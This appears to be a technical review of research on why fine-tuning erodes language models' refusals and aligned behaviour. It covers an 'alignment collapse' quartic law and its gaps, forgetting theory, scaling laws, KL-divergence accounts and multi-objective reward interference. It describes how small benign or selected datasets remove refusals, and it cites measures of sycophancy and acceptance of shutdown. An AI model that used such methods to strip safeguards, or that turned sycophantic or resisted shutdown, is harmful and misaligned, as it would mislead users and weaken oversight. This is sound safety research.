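Harmless fine-tuning often does a lot of damage to a model's refusals, which *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats as a puzzle. If only d of a model's N weight directions matter for refusals, a random update should have only about d/N of its squared length in them. With eight sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in a billion, so harmless fine-tuning should do almost no damage.

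They propose that training starts out avoiding the sensitive directions and then bends into them. Their analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the time t corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and ∇g the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The path of the weights is then

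θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·∇g g + O(t³)

The first term is a straight line away from the starting point. The second is the bend, which arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Writing P for the projection onto the d most sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues set three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to no more than a small number ε.
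2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient nearly avoids the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The bend points into them with at least a certain strength: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

From these conditions they derive a lower bound on the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive each one is:

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − cεt − O(t³)

where c is a constant. The loss is roughly half the square of this quantity. Once the t² term dominates, Springer and colleagues conclude, the loss is at least proportional to λγ²t⁴.

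A simple example is a model with two weights, x, which helps with mathematics, and s, which controls refusals. The safety loss is 4s², and the mathematics loss is −x − xs. Both weights start at zero, where the gradient points only along x, so mathematics training seems harmless. But as x grows, raising s also lowers the mathematics loss. After time t, training has moved x by about t and s by about t²/2. The safety loss is therefore about t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. It is about 0.0001 at time 0.1, 0.0016 at 0.2 and 0.0081 at 0.3.

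Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety seems to collapse suddenly. In their account, safety declines along a smooth curve that starts out almost flat.

### A gap in the proof

The last step of the proof combines the bound on movement with the quadratic formula, which is accurate only up to an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. Most of that movement is in harmless directions and grows in proportion to t, so the error can be as large as t³. For small t, the error can therefore exceed the t⁴ term, although the proof needs it to be smaller. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴.

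This gap matters because the conclusion can be false even when all three conditions hold. For example, the mathematics loss could stay the same while the safety loss became 4(s − x²/2)², which is roughly what it would be if the log-odds of refusing depended on s − x²/2. At the start this loss has the same F as before, and training follows the same path. But x²/2 almost cancels s during training, so the safety loss grows only as t⁸/16. At t = 0.3 it is about 0.000004, compared with 0.0081 for the original loss. The set of safe weights curves in the same direction as the training path, so the path stays close to it. Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but they show only that it can happen this way.

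The sensitive directions also rotate during training. An appendix corrects for this with the term −ρt², where ρ measures the rotation's effect. This term has the same order as the bend, so the appendix requires γ to be greater than ρ. The main text describes the corrections as minor, but Springer and colleagues don't measure γ or ρ.

The law also needs an ideal starting point, at which the model's answers follow the intended distribution exactly. Another appendix replaces this with a weaker condition, but that condition still fails if the safety loss has any slope at the start. A model that has already been through one round of fine-tuning usually does have such a slope. If the first objective moved the weights by D₁, a second update δ adds

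D₁ᵀFδ + ½ δᵀFδ

and the first of these terms is proportional to δ itself. The law therefore describes the first objective much better than it describes any later one.

### Training time is not the number of objectives

Even where the quartic law holds, damage can grow with the square of the number of objectives rather than the fourth power. Suppose n objectives each have their own task weight, like x in the first example, and all bend the path towards the same s. Training on each for a time T moves s by about T²/2, because each new objective's gradient starts with no component along s and develops one only during training. After n objectives, s has moved by nT²/2 and the loss is n²T⁴. One objective trained for the whole time nT would cause a loss of n⁴T⁴.

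With three objectives, that is 9 times the loss from the first, compared with 81 times for a single run three times as long. If some of the objectives push s in the opposite direction, the total is smaller. The growth across objectives comes entirely from the cross terms, and the quartic law doesn't determine their sign.

### Do updates really start out avoiding the sensitive directions?

In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a new task, from its first steps, disproportionately changes a network's weights in directions to which the old task is sensitive. They trained networks on one task and then another, and compared the weight change from the second task with the directions in which the first task's loss curved most sharply. Nearly 10 percent of the change, measured by squared length,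 lay in the most sensitive 0.06 percent of directions. A random change of the same size would have caused about a thousandth of the forgetting.

The overlap remained when the two tasks had almost nothing in common, such as classifying images and then judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues trace it to the old task's training, which leaves the weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Signals passing forwards and backwards through the network have to go through those directions, which therefore shape both what the old task is sensitive to and where the new gradient points. In a simplified analysis, the problem appears in a network with two layers but not in one with a single layer.

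If language models behave the same way, the second of Springer and colleagues' conditions fails and the loss initially grows as t² instead of t⁴. Springer and colleagues also describe this case, in which training directly changes the aligned behaviour, and consider it the simpler one. The early damage would then be larger than the quartic law predicts, but it would grow less steeply. In some of Peng and colleagues' experiments the overlap also increased over the early steps, so a bend may add to an overlap that exists from the start. Their networks were small and learned tasks such as recognising digits, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to refusals in a chat model.

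### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check that sensitivity is concentrated, they estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply. Part of this drop was inevitable, because they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and an F estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Guo, Chen and colleagues' comparison is more informative, because they also used 100 examples for the science questions and still found refusals more concentrated.

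The second test used an overlap score, DᵀFD, calculated separately for each module from the compressed weight changes. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate their replies to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the score clearly separated most of the damaging datasets, such as bad medical advice, from harmless ones, such as dialogue summaries. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Training on this set raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but the set's overlap score didn't clearly stand out from the harmless datasets' scores.

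With LoRA, the score did not reliably track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes an F measured before training less relevant. They also say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, slightly below its original 1.11.

These results support the quadratic formula, at least for full fine-tuning. They don't test the quartic law, because the overlap score depends on where the weights end up, not how they got there. The appendices don't test the law's exponent either, since they contain eigenvalues and overlap scores for individual modules, along with the data and training settings, but no measurements of the loss at successive points in a run.

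Researchers could test this fairly simply by saving the weights every few steps, measuring the average log-probability of the original refusals, and plotting the added loss against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope of 4 would support the law, while a slope of 2 would suggest that the first gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature for the third condition takes too much computation. The full matrix ∇g is far too large, but the condition uses only its product with g, which researchers can estimate by taking a tiny step along g and measuring how the gradient changes.

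The same data could also show whether different objectives reinforce one another. Springer and colleagues report only each dataset's own score, which multiplies F by the same weight changes twice. Using the weight changes from two different datasets instead would give their cross term.

### When forgetting fades

In linear models, researchers can work out what happens over a whole sequence of tasks. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. The model trains on one task at a time until it makes no errors on that task. It has more weights than it needs for any one task, and the theory assumes that a single setting of the weights, w*, solves every task.

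Under these assumptions, training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it. This never moves the weights further from w*, but it can raise the error on earlier tasks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1.

If two tasks are learned once each and are separated by a single angle θ, the worst possible forgetting is ½ cos²θ sin²θ. This is 0.125 at 45 degrees but only about 0.015 at 10 or 80 degrees, so moderately similar tasks interfere most. After ten rounds of both tasks, the worst possible forgetting at any angle falls to about 0.009.

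When tasks are not repeated, their order can cause severe forgetting. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues constructed long sequences in which forgetting comes arbitrarily close to 1, although a perfect joint solution exists. Each task closely resembles the one before, so each step brings the weights only slightly closer to w*. But the last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones, and by then the model fails on nearly all of them.

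If the tasks come in random order, forgetting fades instead. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues proved that after k tasks drawn at random, with repeats, forgetting is at most proportional to 1/k, but their bound also grew with the number of weights, which makes it nearly useless for large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, found a bound of 1/k^¼ that doesn't depend on the model's size. They also proved that in long sequences, random order alone makes forgetting fade, even if no task repeats. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) points out that the 1/k^¼ bound is still far from 1/k, the best rate any method could guarantee.

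Michał Dereziński and Xiaoyu Dong closed that gap in 2026 for ordinary training. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof in October that also covers larger training steps. At this rate, training on ten times as many tasks leaves at most about a tenth as much forgetting.

These guarantees are weaker for safety than they look. They concern average forgetting over all tasks, which can be low even if the model has completely forgotten one of them. Developers also usually do safety training once, before a customer's tasks, rather than at a random point among them. And the assumption that one model can satisfy every objective is reasonable for refusing harmful requests and solving Python exercises, but it fails if a later objective trains a persona to obey every request.

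### A pull instead of a push

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give exact formulas that can follow a single old task, without assuming that one solution fits everything. Their model has p weights, and each task has n examples with random inputs, where n is smaller than p. Let E be the expected squared distance between the model's weights and the old task's solution, and let Δ² be the squared distance between the old solution and each new one. If the data has no noise, their set-up implies

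E after the new task = r·E before it + (1 − r)·Δ²

where r = 1 − n/p. Suppose r is 0.9, Δ² is 100, and the model starts out perfect on the old task. The error then rises to 10, 19, 27.1 and 34.4 over four new tasks. The added damage is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.3, so it shrinks by a tenth each time and the error never exceeds 100.

Damage accumulates more slowly because each new task sets the weights in a tenth of all directions and overwrites whatever was there, including a tenth of the earlier damage. Each objective moves those weights towards particular values instead of shifting them by a fixed amount. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a similar pattern in language models, where the average damage shrank with each added task and some tasks seemed to move the attack success rate towards a level specific to that task.

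Forgetting also depends on the order of tasks. Lin and colleagues found that it is lowest when consecutive tasks are dissimilar and the early tasks are varied. This is consistent with the worst case that Evron, Moroshko and colleagues describe, in which each task closely resembles the tasks just before and after it.

Lin and colleagues also found that a model with far more weights than examples can forget very little, as did Goldfarb and Hand (2025) in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*. In the formula above, r approaches 1 as p grows, and the damage from each task approaches zero. Yet full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, when the formula predicts almost no damage to a model with billions of weights. Peng and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In a network with several layers, new updates concentrate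 in the few directions that the old task depends on most, so the billions of other directions give little protection.

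## How does forgetting scale with training length, data and model size?

Within a single fine-tuning run, forgetting usually rises quickly at first and then slows. Researchers have fitted such curves relating forgetting to the number of training steps, the number of trained weights and the amount of data. Most of the curves measure forgetting by how well a model predicts ordinary text, and only a few studies have checked whether refusals and other aligned behaviour follow the same pattern. All the curves start from a model that has not been fine-tuned on another task, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of a third or fifth objective.

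### Steps and trained weights

Kalajdzievski fitted an early scaling law for forgetting in 2024 by training Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA for 260 steps. One set of runs used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other used 100 news articles published after the model's release. The LoRA ranks ranged from 8 to 256, so training adjusted between 20 million and 640 million weights.

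Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same encyclopedia text. Forgetting is the average negative log-probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the original model's prediction of each next token. Accuracy alone can miss such changes. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on hard science questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but it gave the same answer as the original model to just 67.2 percent of them.

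The fitted law is

forgetting = C − c·[(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

where P is the number of trained weights, N is the number of steps, and C, c, a and b are constants.

| Exponent | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| α, for trained weights | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| β, for steps | 0.147 | 0.104 |
| ρ, the outer power | 7.69 | 7.60 |

Under the formula, forgetting rises more slowly as training continues. The exponents for weights and steps are far below one. The outer exponent is well above one, but it doesn't reverse the slowdown because it applies to a shrinking quantity that the formula subtracts from a ceiling. With the OpenOrca constants and a rank of 8, forgetting rises by about 0.088 between steps 50 and 100, then by 0.037, 0.021 and 0.014 over the next three blocks of 50 steps. Extra weights have less effect, and raising the rank from 8 to 256 adds only about 0.05 at step 200.

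This is weaker evidence against acceleration than the exponents suggest. With any positive exponents, the formula makes each step add less forgetting than the one before, so it could not have fit an accelerating curve. Kalajdzievski also left out the first 50 steps, when the learning rate was warming up. The formula explains 96 to 98 percent of the variation after that, so the later slowing is real, but the analysis would have missed a slow start like the one the quartic law predicts.

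Forgetting also rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. For each 0.1 drop in that loss, forgetting increased by about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles. Kalajdzievski concludes that developers who want a given level of performance on the new data can't avoid the forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights. However, in a further test that included other training methods, the linear fit explained only 19 percent of the variation, compared with 87 percent for the full law.

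Kalajdzievski also read the rank-8 models' replies to 50 harmful instructions. The original model refused 32, the model trained on news refused 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Refusals therefore fell too, but Kalajdzievski counted them at only one point in each run, so we can't tell whether they follow the same curve.

### More data, larger models and a little old text

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the size of the model as well. They pretrained five models at Apple, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including legal documents, emails and mathematics exercises. Each fine-tuning set had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up between 0 and 5 percent of the mixture. Across 1,500 runs, they found

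rise in pretraining loss = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·M)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, M is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining text. A, B, E, α and β are constants that differ between kinds of text.

The data exponent β ranged from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for old books, and the size exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81. Leaving aside the constant E, doubling the data increases forgetting by 7 to 39 percent, and doubling model size reduces it by 20 to 43 percent. On scientific papers, the smallest model forgets about 13 times as much as the largest.

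The constant B is in the hundreds or thousands, so mixing in a small share of pretraining text greatly reduces forgetting. According to the fitted constants, making pretraining text 1 percent of the training mix removes about half of the forgetting that depends on data and model size when the model trains on Wikipedia, and about 96 percent when it trains on mathematics exercises. A rise of about 0.05, the constant E, remains in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to their learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undid some of the benefit of having lowered it.

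They measured each model at the point where it best predicted new text of the fine-tuning kind, and a larger dataset takes more steps to reach that point. D therefore reflects both the amount of data and the length of training. More importantly for aligned behaviour, these models had never learned to refuse anything. Web text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, so mixing in 1 percent of it might preserve general knowledge but not refusals. Replaying safety examples is a different remedy and needs to be tested separately.

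### Distance from the original model

The number of training steps and the amount of data may affect forgetting only through how much they change the model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a single measure of this change that predicts forgetting regardless of training method, and settled on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task. A developer can calculate this without any data from the old tasks.

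The main test used a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. The researchers then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even image, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. They ran about 500 trials per training method and fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate measure.

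| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, weighted by the original model's probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The fourth measure is essentially the DᵀFD of the small-change formula, calculated on the old task. It predicted old-task forgetting less well than a measure that uses only the new task, probably because the formula holds only near the starting weights, and many of these runs used high learning rates and moved far from them.

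For language models the quadratic fit was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness and instruction-following, none of which tested refusals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes forgetting as directly proportional to the KL divergence, but the published fits are quadratic. A quadratic curve can bend upwards or downwards, so a high R² alone doesn't show that forgetting accelerates.

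### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, at the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly unchanged while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. They think this is because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just produced, so it mostly shifts probability between things the model already does.

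Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Rewarding correct answers pushes the model towards using A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent, which keeps their original ratio. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use method B pushes it towards using B every time. Both resulting models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the original, weighted by the new model's probabilities, is 0.92 for the rewarded model and 2.30 for the one trained on demonstrations.

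Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the original model's correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives the model that, by this measure, is closest to the original among all models that always answer correctly. They also proved that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct model available, under conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet.

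Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it pushes the model away from wrong answers. To test whether this or the source of the answers explains the difference in forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of negative examples.

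In the small network, the researchers could also calculate which labels would teach the new task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that KL divergence drives forgetting in that network, because the experiment changed the divergence but kept the supervised method. The same test isn't possible on a chat model, because nobody can calculate those labels for one.

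Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to safety in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They found that Qwen2.5 models trained with automatically checked rewards for mathematics or code kept their safeguards on five sets of harmful prompts. They also proved that if safety and success are statistically independent across a model's possible answers to a prompt, the ideal result of such training leaves safety on that prompt unchanged. The proof treats each prompt separately and assumes that training on one does not affect another. Fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety through this kind of spillover, so the experiments are stronger evidence here than the proof.

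### Does the KL account hold for aligned behaviour?

Later tests on ordinary abilities have had mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning forget less and move less. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence explained about 27 percent of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. Each of that paper's correlations is weak evidence because it rests on only six models.

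Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested safety directly. They trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 for safety, then fine-tuned them on the GSM8K mathematics problems at low to high learning rates, with and without LoRA. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew. When the divergence reached about 0.3 per token, the helpfulness reward had nearly collapsed as well, so a developer would probably notice a problem before going much further.

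*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or code and measured 15 kinds of aligned behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and willingness to accept shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53.

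These averages measure the size of each change but not its direction. With supervised fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and measure improved and 30 got worse. The averages therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning changes aligned behaviour less, but they overstate the damage from supervised fine-tuning.

Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty for KL divergence from the original model to supervised training. As they strengthened the penalty, the average movement fell from 4.68 points to 4.26, 3.80 and then 2.29. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their KL-regularised models had the highest average attack success rate after mathematics training. The strength of the penalty, their use of jailbreak prompts, or both may explain the difference.

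Different behaviours changed at different speeds during training. Sycophancy got worse early and then partly recovered, although the model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point. In Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-following had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint tested and 11.8 points by the end, so more than half of the loss came early, consistent with the fitted curves.

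### A fast fall, then a slow one

The theory of elasticity that Bach and colleagues draw on offers another reason for the early fall. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where they treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. They derive that when a small new dataset is added, the model's compression of each existing dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, adding a small dataset should worsen the fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

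The theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. In practice, safety training comes late, and the fine-tuning that follows usually includes none of the earlier data. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theorem's main limitation.

They tested the idea by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety dropped quickly over the first few hundred unsafe examples and then levelled off. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe. Training models to write positive and then negative film reviews produced the same pattern. This agrees with Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that a model with 256 extra refusals ended up less safe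 than one with none.

Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the early fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, over a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. In both comparisons the later decline was slower. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour. A simpler explanation for the effect of size is that larger models learn more from each example, including unsafe ones.

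Qi, Panda and colleagues recorded a collapse almost step by step while training Llama 2 7B chat on harmful examples.

| Steps | ASR | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | | |
| 2 | 22.4% | 20.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 54.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 11.5 | 0.8 |

The series gives no sign of acceleration in log-odds. The second pair of steps did slightly less damage than the first on that scale (2.4 against 2.9), although it did more than twice as much in percentage points, which looks like a sudden break. The difference in log-odds means little, because the starting rate represents only about five replies out of 330 and the first figure could easily be off by half a unit. The last two steps clearly added less on either scale. However, the data trains directly against refusals, so the series doesn't test whether harmless training has a slow start.

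### Do larger models forget less?

Studies disagree about model size partly because they hold different things fixed. Bethune and colleagues compared models at the point where each had learned the new text best, and the larger ones forgot less. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared models at the same KL divergence, and the larger ones kept more of their safety reward. But Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters when they compared them at equal accuracy on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a good deal of them in reaching high accuracy.

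However, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which larger models forgot more knowledge and reasoning. Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models forget more mainly because they reach a lower loss on the new data. If so, the conflicting results would largely come from stopping training at different points.

The evidence on safety conflicts. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that larger models were more robust, while Ji and colleagues found that their safety declined faster. The first group trained on mathematics and the second on unsafe answers. They could both be right if larger models keep their refusals better when the new data is unrelated to them but lose them sooner when the data teaches the opposite. The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, so these results are little evidence about the largest commercial models.

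### What the curves imply for several objectives

Forgetting that slows within one fine-tuning run may not keep slowing across a sequence of objectives. If forgetting follows the fall in fine-tuning loss, as Kalajdzievski found, then it slows because the model has learned most of what it can from the current data. A new objective brings unfamiliar data and a high loss, so forgetting would speed up again. A sequence of objectives could therefore do more damage than one long run with the same number of steps, even if no objective did more than the one before it.

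Under the KL account, damage can also build up, but the KL divergence limits it. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that the average rise in the probability of undesirable replies is at most √(KL/2). The divergence must be measured on the prompts of interest, such as harmful requests, and not on the new task. A divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points, and 0.08 allows at most 20.

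For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so this ceiling grows only in proportion to the distance. The ceiling for several small updates together is never higher than the sum of their separate ceilings. The actual damage can still accelerate within that limit, for instance if the first objective does much less harm than its ceiling allows and the second does almost as much as its ceiling allows.

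The possible loss of safety also depends on the model's current ASR. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that for a small KL divergence, the largest possible fall in average reward is about √(2·KL·V), where V is the variance of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a harmful one, V is p(1−p) for an ASR of p. A divergence of 0.02 from the current model can then raise an ASR of 5 percent by about 5 points, but can raise an ASR of 50 percent by about 10 points in a model that earlier objectives have already weakened.

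The table compares three equal objectives with one, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Quantity | Three objectives relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets act as one larger dataset in the law of Bethune and colleagues | Rise in pretraining loss, without E | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| Small updates at right angles | Ceiling on harmful replies | 1.7 times |
| Small updates in the same direction | Ceiling on harmful replies | 3 times |

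In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, fine-tuning on three tasks raised the average attack success rate (ASR) 1.4 times as much as fine-tuning on the first task alone for Mistral 7B, and 1.6 times as much for Llama 3 8B. Both ratios fall within the range for pooled data, but this may be a coincidence, because Bethune and colleagues measured pretraining loss in models without safety training.

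The link between KL divergence and aligned behaviour has more direct support, because Sabbaghi and colleagues measured safety rewards and Elcock and colleagues measured 15 behaviours. Ji and colleagues also tested whether safety falls quickly early in training, but only with data that reversed the safety behaviour. Nobody has yet fitted any of these laws to a model trained on several new objectives in turn, measuring its refusals after each one.

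## What happens when several objectives are trained at the same time?

When a developer trains several objectives jointly, every training step can correct a decline in any of them, so joint training often preserves more than training in sequence. But it doesn't protect all the objectives equally, because the developer has to combine them into one score, and a model can raise that score by getting better at the easy objectives and worse at a hard one. Few experiments vary the number of objectives, and those that do provide little evidence that each addition does more damage than the one before.

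### One score for several objectives

Suppose an answer earns a separate reward r for each of M objectives. The usual way to combine them, called linear scalarization, multiplies each reward by a weight λ and adds the results:

s = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_M r_M

Reinforcement learning then raises the combined score s. The weights, which normally add up to 1, can greatly change a model's behaviour. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained Llama 2 7B to follow weights stated in the prompt, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

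Not all objectives compete. Lee and colleagues also trained models to write summaries that gave a post's main point and added nothing the post didn't state. The two reward models scored summaries almost independently, so there was little trade-off between the two objectives.

When objectives compete, training tends to favor the easier one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the drawbacks of combining several goals into one reward. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference.

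### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a rule for which objectives will improve. A small training step makes answers with a high combined score more likely. The expected reward for objective m then changes by approximately

η × the average over prompts of Cov(r_m, s)

where η is the step size and the covariance is taken over the model's own answers to each prompt. An objective improves if the answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective. If they tend to do badly on it, the covariance is negative and the objective gets worse.

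For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = λ_m Var(r_m) + Σ_(j≠m) λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

The first part is the objective's own pull, which is never negative, and the second is the pull of all the other objectives, which can be negative.

In Lu and Jiang's simplified model, where a prompt has one good answer and one bad answer of probability p, the covariance is

p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad)

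Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the good answer refuses, and the bad answer complies. A harmlessness reward gives the good answer 1 and the bad answer 0. Rewards for helpfulness, detail, friendliness and clear layout all do the reverse. The table shows what happens as a developer adds these objectives with equal weights, for a step size of 1 and a 5 percent chance of the bad answer.

| Objectives | Score of refusal | Score of harmful answer | Covariance for harmlessness | Change in log-odds of harmful answer per step |
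|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.048 | −1.00 |
| + helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| + detail | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.016 | +0.33 |
| + friendliness | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.024 | +0.50 |
| + layout | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.029 | +0.60 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness objectives cancel out, and the third objective pushes training towards harmful answers. After ten steps on all three objectives, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 5 to about 60 percent. The combined score also rises, from 0.35 to 0.53, so a developer who watches only that score would see steady progress.

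Adding an objective can therefore turn a safe training run into a damaging one, but the law gives no reason to expect each new objective to do more damage than the last. The four added objectives shift the last column by 1.00, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10. If the developer summed the rewards instead of averaging them, each would shift it by 1. The attack success rate could still rise by more percentage points with each objective, because it starts near zero.

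The law also implies that a small step can't make every objective worse. The weighted covariances add up to the variance of s, which is never negative, so at least one objective improves unless all the answers have the same combined score. The covariances depend on the model's current answers and can change sign during training, so an objective may improve at first and decline later.

### Accuracy, brevity and clarity

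Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining objectives on competition mathematics problems. Five combine the rewards and four combine the gradients. Each answer could earn one point for being correct, one for being shorter than the average answer so far in training, and one for showing its steps clearly and marking its final answer.

They also trained the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on each objective alone. The table gives averages over three seeds.

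| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy, in points | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.0% | | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 5.9 | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 34.9 | 1,020 |
| Brevity | 0.0% | 15.3 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 14.1 | 113 |

When accuracy was the only objective, it peaked at 59 percent and then fell by 5.9 points. With all three objectives, it peaked at 50 to 51 percent and fell by 13.5 to 15.7 points, depending on which of three methods weighted the objectives. Reinforcement learning is somewhat unstable even with one objective, but most of the larger fall came from combining the three objectives.

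The answers probably became too short to include the necessary working. The brevity reward compares each answer's length with a running average, so as answers shrink, the model has to write even less to keep earning it.

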